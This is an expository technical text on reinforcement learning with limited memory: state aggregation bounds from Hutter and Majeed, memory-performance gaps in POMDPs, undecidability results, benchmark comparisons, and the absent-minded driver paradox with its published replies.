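The formula includes neither the number of possible percepts nor any hidden state of the environment. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) points out that an MDP built from camera images needs more states when the resolution increases, even if the extra detail does not affect reward. Grouping histories by action values ignores such detail. The bound also holds for environments where exact prediction needs infinitely many classes.

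### When the best action is not enough

Most of the 9 million states record differences in value that never change which action is best. It is tempting to keep only the best action, but Hutter gives a counterexample. The agent observes one of two states, 0 and 1, and chooses between two actions:

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | always 0 |
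| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

If $\gamma$ is below 2/5, α is the better action in both states, so grouping histories by best action puts them all into a single group. Suppose the surrogate averages each action's reward over the two states, weighting each state by how often an agent that always takes that action is in it. Always taking α keeps the agent in state 0, so α has a reward of 1/6 in the surrogate. Always taking β puts the agent in each state half the time, so β has a reward of 1/4. The surrogate's optimal policy therefore always takes β, although α is better after every history. The average for α is low because α leads to the state where both actions give little reward. Hutter notes that other examples work for larger $\gamma$.

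In this example, the optimal values of the two states are far apart (1/6 and 1 if $\gamma=0$). Hutter therefore considered grouping histories that share a best action and whose optimal values $V^*$ are within $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0$, the surrogate's optimal policy is optimal in the environment. For positive $\varepsilon$, he proved that the surrogate's optimal values are within $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the true ones. He could not prove that the surrogate's optimal policy performs well in the environment, and posed this as Open Problem 10. A positive answer would have made the number of states proportional to the number of actions instead of exponential in it.

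Hutter had a partial argument for a positive answer. Averaged over a group of histories, the surrogate's chosen action is nearly as good as the best one, so it can be much worse only after histories with little total weight. These histories do invalidate the argument, as Hutter warned they might. According to *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021), Jan Leike soon found a counterexample, which appears in the journal version of Hutter's paper, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016).

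A case with $\gamma=0$, where only the next reward counts, shows how the grouping can fail:

| Situation | Reward for α | Reward for β |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| y | 0.500 | 0 |

Action α is best in both situations, and the optimal values differ by only 0.01, so x and y can share a group. Suppose α always leads to y and β always leads to x. If the surrogate again weights each action by where it leads, α has value 0.500 and β has value 0.505. Its policy takes β, which in y yields 0 instead of 0.5. This loss stays at 0.5 as the small differences in the table shrink toward zero, so no bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ can hold.

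Majeed and Hutter repaired the grouping by also recording which actions are nearly optimal. Action β is nearly as good as α in x but not in y, so the two situations now belong to different groups. They count an action as nearly optimal if its value is within $\eta=\frac{1+3\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ of the best. If an action is not nearly optimal for a group, it falls short of the best by more than $\eta$ after every history in that group. The surrogate's values are within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the group's averages, an error too small to make such an action look best. The surrogate's policy therefore loses at most $\eta$ per step and at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

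Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, had stated a result of this kind as a conjecture earlier the same year, after a search through random MDPs had turned up no counterexample. The number of states is at most

$$\frac{4\,|\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal A|-1}}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is again the largest acceptable loss. The factor $2^{|\mathcal A|-1}$ counts the ways in which the actions other than the best one can be nearly optimal or not. For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, the bound falls from 9 million states to 16,000.

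### Splitting actions into binary choices

Both bounds still grow exponentially with the number of actions. In their 2020 paper, Majeed and Hutter avoid this by letting the agent choose an action one bit at a time. With 16 actions, each action has a four-bit code. After each of the first three bits, the agent sees its last observation again and receives a reward of 0. After the fourth bit, the environment carries out the action and returns a real percept.

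The agent now takes $d=\log_2|\mathcal A|$ steps for every step of the environment. Its discount factor per bit is $\lambda=\gamma^{1/d}$, so that $d$ bits together discount by $\gamma$. For 16 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda$ is about 0.974. If the number of actions is not a power of two, several codes can represent the same action.

Each bit selects half of the remaining actions. Majeed and Hutter prove that the optimal value of a bit is the value of the best action still available after it, discounted for the bits still to come. They also prove that a nearly optimal policy for the bits gives a nearly optimal policy for the original actions. Hutter's grid therefore needs only two coordinates, whatever the number of actions. Partly completed codes add histories, but these fit into the same grid because they need no new coordinates.

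The price is a longer horizon, since $1-\lambda$ is roughly $(1-\gamma)/d$. Substituting $\lambda$ for $\gamma$ in the bound for two actions, with the constant 3 improved to 2, gives

$$|\mathcal S|\leq\frac{4\,(d+1-\gamma)^6}{\gamma^2\varepsilon'^2(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

The number of actions now enters only through the sixth power of its logarithm. In 2021, Majeed and Hutter combined binary choices with the grouping by nearly optimal actions, which reduced the bound to

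$$|\mathcal S|\leq\frac{16\,(d+1-\gamma)^3}{\gamma\,\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, the four bounds are:

| What the state records | 2 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | 9 million | $4\times10^{55}$ |
| Action values, with binary choices | 8.7 million | 23 billion |
| Optimal value, best action, nearly optimal actions | 16,000 | 2.1 billion |
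| The same, with binary choices | 24,000 | 1.2 million |

Binary choices bring no real benefit with two actions, but they help enormously with 16. All four bounds grow quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1 or the acceptable loss shrinks. With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and an acceptable loss of 1 percent of the value scale, the smallest bound is 16 million states. Majeed and Hutter suspect their last bound may be close to the best possible for this method, but they leave proving a matching lower bound to future work.

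### Finite groups without finite memory

The theorem guarantees that a suitable feature map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that an agent with finite memory can compute it. A bound of 16,000 states therefore does not imply that an agent with 14 bits of memory can act nearly optimally in every environment with two actions.

Finding the map is hard because its definition uses the optimal action values. Hutter notes that anyone who knew those values could read off the optimal policy and would not need a surrogate. He proposes searching a large set of candidate maps instead, since the theorem allows the search to ignore whether the groups form an MDP. But solving a surrogate does not show whether its grouping is bad, because even a surrogate with a single state has an exact solution to its own Bellman equations. Hutter therefore proposes comparing maps, and merging two groups only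 if the surrogate's optimal values and policy stay the same. Majeed extends this comparison to approximate values. One map may then be within $\varepsilon$ of a second, and the second within $\varepsilon$ of a third, while the first and third are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. As a result, how the algorithm sorts the maps into sets of similar ones depends on the order in which it considers them.

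A small number of groups is also easy to achieve. Any deterministic policy $\pi$ defines a grouping $\phi(h)=\pi(h)$ with only $|\mathcal A|$ groups, each named after an action. An agent that takes the action named by its current group follows $\pi$ exactly, so if $\pi$ is optimal, the agent loses no value in any environment. Hutter describes a way to reduce this to a single group by renaming the actions after each history so that the best one always has the same name. The optimal policy is then constant, because the renaming contains the information about which action is best. Hutter's theorem is more useful because it shows that one can solve a small MDP and obtain a good policy for the original environment. Grouping by best action does not guarantee this, as the example with α and β shows.

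The guessing game shows that even a perfect grouping may be out of reach for a finite memory. Let the bits come from the binary counting sequence, and let $\phi(h)$ be the next bit. After every history, the optimal action values are

$$Q^*(h,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}&\text{if }a=\phi(h),\\[2ex]\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ these values are 10 and 9. All histories in a group have exactly the same action values, so two groups satisfy the theorem's condition with $\varepsilon=0$.

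The surrogate has the right reward for each group and action, but not the right transitions. If its weights reflect how often each pair of bits occurs in the long run, the next group is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the actual sequence, the step number determines the next group. The surrogate's action values are still exact because both groups have the same optimal value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its optimal policy is to guess the bit that names the current group, which is right every time.

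An agent whose state always determined the current group would never guess wrong. But every finite-state agent guesses right only half the time on this sequence, so no finite-state agent's state always determines which of the two groups it is in. The theorem guarantees that the surrogate's policy loses no value, while every finite-state agent averages a value of 5 instead of 10.

The same problem can occur when the environment has only two hidden states. In the two-lever machine, $d$ is the number of results favoring left minus the number favoring right. Let $\phi(h)$ be $d$ clipped to the range from $-20$ to $20$, which gives 41 groups. In the two outermost groups, the agent is almost certain which lever is better, so more evidence barely changes the action values. For $\gamma=0.9$, the values of an action differ by at most about three millionths within a group. That difference is far too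 small to make the wrong lever look better in the surrogate, so the surrogate's policy is exactly optimal. But no finite-state agent can follow the optimal policy here.

The 41-group map is not updatable. After a result favoring right, an agent in group 20 should move to group 19 if $d$ was exactly 20, but stay in group 20 if $d$ was larger. The group alone does not determine which case applies. To compute the map, the agent must store $d$ itself, which has no upper limit.

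If a map is updatable, a finite-state agent can use its groups as agent states, and Hutter's loss bound applies to that agent. The four-observation process is an example, since the latest observation determines the group. For the levers, the obvious updatable substitute is a counter that stops at 20 and $-20$. If 30 results favor left and the next 25 favor right, $d$ is 5 but the counter has gone from 20 to $-5$, so the agent pulls the wrong lever. One counter state can therefore contain histories with different best levers, and the theorem gives no useful bound for this grouping. In the long run, the agent still pulls the wrong lever less than once in a million steps. The theorem can't be used to show that its average loss is this small, because Hutter's condition applies to every history, however unlikely.

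## The reward lost to a memory limit in a known environment

The agent's expected reward from the start is a less demanding test than a guarantee after every history. If the designer knows the environment exactly, any loss compared with a history-based agent comes from the memory limit alone. Remembering the past may still be useful because the environment can have hidden states.

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff measure this loss in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026). Let $V^*$ be the optimal value before the first step, and let $\Pi_B$ contain the agents with $B$ bits of memory, and so at most $2^B$ states. The memory-performance gap is

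$$D(B)=V^*-\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_B}V^\pi.$$

As in Hutter's bounds, values omit the factor $1-\gamma$, so for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$ they range from 0 to 10. Extra states cannot lower the best achievable value, so the gap never grows as $B$ increases.

### Cutting off the far future

With discounting, the gap tends to zero as the agent is allowed more states, in every environment with finitely many actions and percepts, even one with infinitely many hidden states. An agent can store everything that happens in the first $H$ steps and act as an optimal policy would, then enter a final state and repeat one action forever. It can lose reward only after those $H$ steps, and all later rewards together are worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$.

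The agent needs one state for each history it may have to act on. Some optimal policy is deterministic, so the percepts determine the actions and the agent need not store both. With $|\mathcal E|$ possible percepts, the number of histories is

$$1+|\mathcal E|+\dots+|\mathcal E|^{H-1}=\frac{|\mathcal E|^H-1}{|\mathcal E|-1}.$$

For four percepts and a loss of at most 1 percent of the value scale, the requirements are:

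| Discount factor | Steps | Histories | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5,461 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 44 | $10^{26}$ | 87 |
| 0.99 | 459 | $7\times10^{275}$ | 917 |

Eighty-seven bits is less than eleven bytes, but the designer would have to specify an action for each of $10^{26}$ states. At $\gamma=0.9$, halving the loss takes about 13 more bits.

The argument covers only the value at the start. In the guessing game with the binary counting sequence, an agent with 45 states can store the first 44 answers and reach a starting value above 9.9, although in the long run it is right only half the time.

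*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) describes a less wasteful construction for finite POMDPs. Its algorithm builds a finite-state agent that loses at most $\varepsilon$ from any initial belief, if the agent starts in the right state. Each round adds a state for every combination of an action and a choice of next state for each observation. With two actions and four observations, a one-state agent grows to 3 states, then 165, then about 1.5 billion. Between rounds, a linear program finds states that the agent can replace, without loss, with a random choice among the others. An exactly optimal agent may need infinitely many states, as with the two-lever machine.

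### Long-run average reward

If the agent's goal is its average reward over an endless run, cutting off the future is useless, because the first $H$ steps have no effect on the average. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, nevertheless proved that finite memory is enough to come close. For every finite POMDP, every initial belief and every $\varepsilon>0$, some finite-state agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of

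$$\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n r_t\Big].$$

On the two-lever machine, the loss can fall quickly as the agent gets more states. A history-based agent averages 2/3, and each pull of the wrong lever earns 1/3 less on average. By Cover and Hellman's bound, the loss is therefore at least 1/9 with two states, 1/27 with four and 1/387 with eight.

The general theorem is harder to prove. An agent could round its belief to one of finitely many values, but rounding errors might build up over an endless run. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind came with no guarantee.

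The proof starts from a result of Venel and Ziliotto. With probability close to 1, an agent can bring its belief near some belief $p^*$ in finitely many steps without losing much value on average. From $p^*$ there is an optimal policy $\sigma$ under which the average reward converges with probability 1 to a fixed number $g(x)$, where $x$ is the hidden state when the agent starts following $\sigma$. The agent does not know $x$, so it does not know $g(x)$.

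The hidden states that are possible under $p^*$ can be grouped by their value of $g$. After any later history, what Chatterjee and colleagues call the super-support lists, for each group, the set of hidden states that the environment could now be in if it had started in that group. There are only finitely many super-supports, because a finite set has finitely many subsets. The sets in a super-support never overlap. If two of them shared a hidden state, the average reward from that state on would have to equal both groups' values of $g$, but those values differ.

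The finite-state agent follows $\sigma$ in long blocks. For each possible list, the designer chooses one sample history that leads to it. At the start of a block, the agent acts as if the sample history for its present list had just occurred, and it records only the events of the block. At the end, it works out the new list, switches to the corresponding sample history and forgets the rest. The real and sample histories may give the hidden states different probabilities, but this doesn't lower the long-run average, since $\sigma$ earns the same average from every state in a set. The probability of each group also remains the same as under $p^*$. With long enough blocks, the expected average in every block is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

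A small example shows why the agent needs the whole list. The environment alternates between two hidden states, starting in the first with probability 1/4, and the agent receives no signals. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Both states are always possible, so an agent that remembers only which states are possible learns nothing and averages 1/2. An agent that also remembers which state is currently more likely needs two memory states and averages 3/4.

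Some other goals do require infinite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues cite environments where an agent with unlimited memory achieves a goal with probability 1 and every finite-state agent fails with probability 1. In a simple game of this kind, a hidden prize arrives with probability 1/2 at each step the agent waits, unless it is already there. Pressing a button collects the prize and restarts the game, but pressing before the prize arrives breaks the machine forever. The goal is to collect infinitely many prizes. An agent that waits 11 steps, then 12, then 13 and so on breaks the machine with probability below 0.1 percent. A deterministic finite-state agent that keeps pressing has a longest wait, so each press carries at least some fixed risk, and the machine eventually breaks. If the goal is average reward instead, unlimited memory has no advantage in this game, because ever longer waits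 make prizes so rare that their average tends to zero.

### Why no computable bound exists

The theorem does not give the number of states an agent needs, and no algorithm can compute a bound on that number for every POMDP. This follows from a result in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999). The proof relies on probabilistic finite automata, which change state at random after each letter. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether some string has a probability of acceptance above a given threshold. If the letters are actions and the agent observes nothing, choosing a string is a planning problem. The paper uses this connection to prove that several questions about the best policy in a POMDP are undecidable.

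No algorithm can decide whether the optimal average reward of a POMDP is at least $x+\varepsilon$ or at most $x-\varepsilon$, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. We can list all deterministic finite-state agents and compute the average reward of each, since an agent and a finite POMDP together form a finite Markov chain. If the optimal value is at least $x+\varepsilon$, then by the theorem we will eventually find an agent that earns more than $x$. If it is at most $x-\varepsilon$, no such agent exists and the search never ends.

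If we could compute a bound on the number of states needed, we could stop the search after checking the finitely many agents within that bound. If none earned more than $x$, we could conclude that the value was at most $x-\varepsilon$. That would decide an undecidable question, so every computable bound on the memory needed is too low for some POMDP.

With discounting, the truncation argument provides a computable bound, so an algorithm can approximate the optimal value as closely as desired. Whether the value exceeds an exact threshold is still undecidable. If the value equals the threshold, no approximation is close enough to rule out that it is slightly higher.

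Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013) showed in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* that, even if only finite-state agents are considered, it remains undecidable whether one can keep the long-run average reward above a threshold with probability 1 when the number of states is not fixed. If the number is fixed, a designer can check every deterministic agent, although this may take a very long time.

In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) tried three faster search methods on ten small POMDPs with a limited number of steps. They ran each method 100 times for each problem and memory size, mostly with one to four memory states. The searches were more likely to find an optimal policy when they had more memory states than that policy needed, so spare memory can help a designer even when it cannot raise the best possible value.

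### What makes a loss unavoidable

The truncation argument limits the gap from above. Kutay and colleagues limit it from below by looking for beliefs that call for different actions. The total loss of an agent in a POMDP is the sum of what its actions cost at each step:

$$V^*-V^\pi=\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(V^*(b_t)-Q^*(b_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $b_t$ is the exact belief after the observation at time $t$. Forgetting something costs nothing if the agent would have chosen an equally good action anyway.

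To find a loss at time $t$, choose $N$ sets of beliefs and give each a label. For any given current observation, each label must have its own best action, and every other action must cost at least $\eta$. All remaining beliefs go unlabeled. Kutay and colleagues call such a choice a decision witness. Let $E$ be the event that the belief has a label, $\Theta$ the label, $o_t$ the current observation and $s_t$ the agent's memory. Whenever the right side is positive,

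$$V^*-V^\pi\;\geq\;\gamma^t\,\eta\;P(E)\;\frac{H(\Theta\mid o_t,E)-I(\Theta;s_t\mid o_t,E)-1}{\log_2N}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the reward lost by making a mistake, and $P(E)$ is how often the agent faces such a choice. $H$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, after the agent has seen the current observation. $I$ is how much of that uncertainty the memory removes, which is at most $B$ bits.

The proof treats the choice of action as a guess at the label. On $E$, the agent acts correctly only if its memory and the current observation identify the label. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives a lower bound on the probability of a wrong guess. If there are 1,024 equally likely labels and the observation gives no information about them, an agent with four bits of memory guesses wrong at least half the time.

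Unlike the finite-state agents defined earlier, the agents in this theorem can keep track of time and use the current observation without taking up any memory. Since even they cannot avoid the loss, the bound also holds for agents without these advantages.

### Tracking a position on a circle

In one example, Kutay and colleagues calculated the gap exactly. An object starts at random in one of $K$ positions on a circle and moves a random number of places at each step. With probability $q$, a beacon shows the object's new position. Otherwise the agent sees only how far the object has just moved. The agent earns 1 for naming the position correctly. The first observation comes from a beacon, so an agent that adds up the moves is always right.

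An agent with $B$ bits makes no errors when the beacon appears. At other steps, all $K$ positions are equally likely given only the latest move, and the memory has at most $2^B$ states, so the agent is right with probability at most $2^B/K$. If $2^B$ divides $K$, the agent can reach this bound by storing the remainder when the position is divided by $2^B$, because the old remainder and the latest move determine the new one. If it instead stored which quarter of the circle the object was in, a small move could leave it unsure whether the object had crossed into the next quarter.

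After the first step, the discounted number of steps without a beacon is $\gamma(1-q)/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap is

$$D(B)=\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{2^B}{K}\Big).$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, $q=0.1$ and $K=16$, the first factor is 8.1:

| Bits | Chance of being right without a beacon | Loss out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

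Here the last bit recovers more reward than the first three combined. As the number of positions on the circle grows, any fixed number of bits becomes nearly useless, and the loss approaches 8.1. In the two-lever machine, by contrast, a few states remove most of the loss.

The calculation counts possible positions directly instead of using Fano's inequality, which would prove only that an agent with two bits errs in at least a quarter of the steps without a beacon. The agent actually errs in three quarters of them. The best agent here needs no clock, but it benefits from seeing the current observation without having to store it. If the four states also had to hold that observation, a deterministic agent could name only four of the 16 positions, even when the beacon appeared, and the loss would be 7.5.

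The formula is exact only if the sensor always works. If one reading in ten fails, Kutay and colleagues' bounds place the loss with two bits between 3.7 and 7.0.

### Tests on eleven benchmarks

Kutay and colleagues also designed RECAP, a method for using a small memory. The agent's state stands for one of at most $2^B$ representative beliefs. When an observation arrives, the agent corrects the stored belief by Bayes' rule, acts, predicts the next belief and stores the representative nearest to it. An algorithm selects the representatives from 256 sample beliefs, penalizing inaccurate beliefs, errors that carry over to the next step, and reward lost through wrong actions.

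They compared RECAP with six other ways of using the same memory on 11 standard POMDPs with 4 to 39 hidden states. Each average covers 3,000 runs. The table also gives the results for a window of recent observations and for an agent that tracks its belief without a memory limit:

| Benchmark | Bits | RECAP | Window | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting and inspecting parts | 2 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
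| Robot with a movable marker | 2 | 2.73 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| Aircraft identification | 2 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| Line with two goals | 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Docking a shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| Server network | 3 | 272.62 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| Noisy one-dimensional maze | 3 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Routing queries | 3 | 355.80 | 247.24 | 356.43 |
| Small hallway | 4 | 2.72 | 0.19 | 2.72 |
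| 4×4 grid | 4 | 3.71 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| Two-level grid | 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

RECAP had the best or joint best average on nine benchmarks and came second on the server network and the noisy maze. On eight of the 11, it came within 1 percent of the full-belief agent. On the two-level grid, it earned less than a third as much as the full-belief agent but did far better than the other methods with four bits.

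The best method on the server network averaged 275.60, only 3 points more than RECAP, but each average has a standard error of about 3 points across runs, so small differences there mean little. The window's failures are much too large to be noise, and they reflect how few observations fit into two to four bits. The shuttle task, for example, has five possible observations, so eight states cannot record even the last two in order.

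All the methods use the same approximate planner and differ only in what they remember. Because the planner is approximate, the full-belief agent is not exactly optimal, so the comparison doesn't measure $D(B)$ itself.

### When a window is enough

A short window works well when old information soon stops mattering. An environment has filter stability if two observers who start with different beliefs come to agree as they see the same actions and observations. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020), by Kara and Yüksel, shows that the speed of this convergence controls the loss from using a window. An agent that remembers only recent steps is like an observer who started the window with the wrong belief.

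Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, give an explicit bound for environments with $S$ hidden states. They assume that every hidden state can follow every other in one step with probability at least $\alpha$, and that every hidden state produces every observation with probability at least $\beta$. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a window of $m$ observations with the actions between them, the loss due to the window is at most

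$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad\rho=S\alpha\beta.$$

Suppose a hidden state with two values changes with probability 0.4 at each step, and a sensor shows it correctly with probability 0.8. Then $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.2$ and $\rho=0.16$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1, on a scale from −10 to 10, once the window holds 36 observations. If the agent has two actions, storing these observations and the 35 actions between them takes 71 bits.

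The agent can need far less memory than the formula gives. If the hidden state were drawn afresh at every step, with both values equally likely, the agent would need only the latest observation, but the formula would still give 28. At the other extreme, the hidden state of the two-lever machine never changes, so $\alpha$ is zero and the bound does not shrink as the window grows.

Under average reward, there may be no window long enough for an agent to come close to the optimum. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which an initial signal tells the agent which of two subsystems it is in. The subsystems require different actions, but identical sequences of actions and signals, of any length, can occur in both. The optimal average is 5/6, but no agent with a fixed window can average more than 1/2. As with the lamp and the bell, a finite-state agent can remember the signal.

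*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) describes an earlier result that rules out such cases by requiring the long-run average to be the same from every initial state. Under this condition, finite windows are enough to come close to the optimum if the policy may change over time, but the result does not give the window length required. When there are no signals, a window is always enough to come close to the optimum. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the agent can then follow a sequence of actions that eventually repeats.

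### When a recursive summary does better

Kutay and colleagues show that a recursive summary, such as a running count, can beat a window even when only the last few steps matter. In their example, a packet has a hidden label, 0 or 1, with 0 more likely at first. At each step the agent sees the packet's age and a noisy report of the label, and earns 1 for guessing the label correctly. New packets arrive at random times, at most $2^B-1$ steps apart.

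The reports for a given packet are equally reliable, so their order doesn't matter. An agent that stores the number of ones since the packet arrived acts optimally and needs $2^B$ states, which is exactly its budget. With three bits, a packet can produce up to seven reports. The better guess is 0 after 0000001, which contains a single one, and 1 after 1110001, which contains four. A window of three past reports and the current one contains 0001 in both cases, so an agent that uses it must sometimes make the worse guess. Kutay and colleagues proved that an agent that stores the count earns strictly more than one that uses such a window for every budget of at least three bits.

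The best summary depends on the environment, but some simple summaries are useful in many environments. In *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) studied averages in which each observation's weight shrinks exponentially with its age. They proved that in some environments an agent needs much less data to learn from these averages than from windows of recent observations. A finite-state agent must round the averages to store them, so needing less data does not by itself show how many bits the agent saves.

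## Why a forgetful agent may need chance or a clock

After deciding what an agent remembers, a designer must choose how it acts in each state. In a fixed environment, a history-based agent has an optimal policy that never uses chance, and it never gains by departing from a plan that was optimal at the start. Neither is always true of agents with limited memory.

A history-based agent does not need chance because an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers averaged:

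$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,Q^*_\nu(h,a)\;\leq\;\max_aQ^*_\nu(h,a).$$

Some single action after $h$ is therefore at least as good as any random choice. (Opponents who can anticipate an agent's choices are another matter.)

To see why the agent keeps to its plan, split the plan's starting value at step $t$. It is the value of the earlier rewards plus

$$\gamma^{t-1}\sum_hP^\pi(h)\,V^\pi_\nu(h),$$

where the sum runs over all histories before step $t$. Suppose that after some history $h$ of positive probability, the agent could do better than its plan. It could then have planned the better behavior for $h$ alone, which would have raised one term and left the others unchanged. The original plan would not have been optimal.

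Both arguments depend on choosing what the agent does after one history without changing what it does after any other. A finite-state agent cannot do this, because a new action in one state applies after every history that leads to that state.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver is on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he takes neither, he ends up at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he is an agent with a single state.

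There are two deterministic plans. Always exiting gives 0, and always continuing gives 1. If the driver instead exits with probability $z$ at each intersection, his expected payoff is

$$U(z)=4(1-z)z+(1-z)^2=(1-z)(1+3z).$$

The derivative is $2-6z$, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25, but the driver must toss it at each intersection, because a single toss at the bar would only choose between plans worth 0 and 1.

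Chance helps because the driver uses the same probability twice, which makes the payoff quadratic in $z$. If a state can occur only once in a run, the payoff is linear in the probabilities the agent uses there, so some deterministic choice is at least as good. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell (1957). They also prove a converse, that if a state can occur twice in one run, chance is strictly better for some payoffs, such as a prize for taking different actions on the two visits. They call this repetition absentmindedness. An agent with $N$ states must repeat one within $N+1$ steps.

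*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical case in which a recommendation system runs on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. Its designers want to find out which content people like. A deterministic rule would show every user the same content and teach the designers very little, so each phone should choose at random.

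### Whether to change the plan at the intersection

Suppose the driver cannot randomize and has planned to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting gives him $\frac12\cdot0+\frac12\cdot4=2$ on average, while continuing gives 1. He now wants to exit, although his preferences have not changed and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection.

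Randomizing does not remove the conflict. Under the plan $z=1/3$, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times out of three, so he believes he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he can choose a new exit probability for this intersection and any later one, he expects

$$\tfrac35(1-z)(1+3z)+\tfrac25(1+3z).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1.8 at $z=2/3$, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find only one plan that the driver would not want to revise in this way, which is to exit with probability 5/9. But at the bar, that plan is worth only about 1.19.

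Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver can choose only what he does at the present intersection and must take his behavior at the other one as given. Suppose he exits there with probability 1/3. Exiting now gives him $\frac25\cdot4=\frac85$. Continuing gives him an average of 2 from the first intersection and 1 from the second, or $\frac35\cdot2+\frac25\cdot1=\frac85$ overall. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

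The two values agree because of a general relationship that Tewolde and colleagues use to study such problems. For the driver it reads

$$U'(z)=(2-z)\,\big[\text{value of exiting now}-\text{value of continuing now}\big],$$

where $2-z$ is the expected number of intersections he reaches. At the best plan the derivative is zero, so the bracket must be zero too.

Other replies reach the same plan from different assumptions. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a proper model never lets a decision maker face the same state twice in one run. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first. If both follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3. Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders only at the first intersection, so the calculation is the same as at the bar. Lipman describes the opposite approach,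 in which the driver's current choice also applies later, which again gives an exit probability of 5/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept that each assumption removes the conflict but do not think any of them is required. They ask why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he may soon face identical circumstances. They also object that Gilboa's game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues. This equilibrium yields a payoff of 2, which the original driver cannot achieve.

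They consider the puzzle strongest when the driver cannot randomize. The reply of Aumann and colleagues has a problem in that case, because no deterministic plan passes their test. If the driver continues at the other intersection, he should exit at this one. If he always exits, he knows that he is at the first intersection and should continue. A forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points this out and recommends that the driver recompute the plan he would have made at the bar and follow it.

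Tewolde and colleagues show that two ways of reasoning at the intersection always support the best randomized plan. In the first, from Aumann and colleagues, the driver counts visits to intersections and changes only one action. In the second, he assumes that his choice applies at both intersections and weighs whole runs instead of visits. Every run includes at least one intersection, so this calculation is the same as the one he makes at the bar. If he cannot randomize, this calculation also supports the plan to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver counts visits but assumes that his choice applies at both intersections, so runs that reach the second intersection count twice.

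A passenger's beliefs can change when he reaches an intersection, even if he has nothing to decide. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997), a car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that its passenger cannot tell apart. Before the trip, the passenger gives the car a 1/4 chance of passing both. At an intersection, he raises this to 1/3, although he has learned nothing new. A ticket that costs \$30 and pays \$100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad purchase before the trip but a good one at an intersection. Buying at every intersection earns \$5 on average, because the passenger holds two tickets whenever the car passes both.

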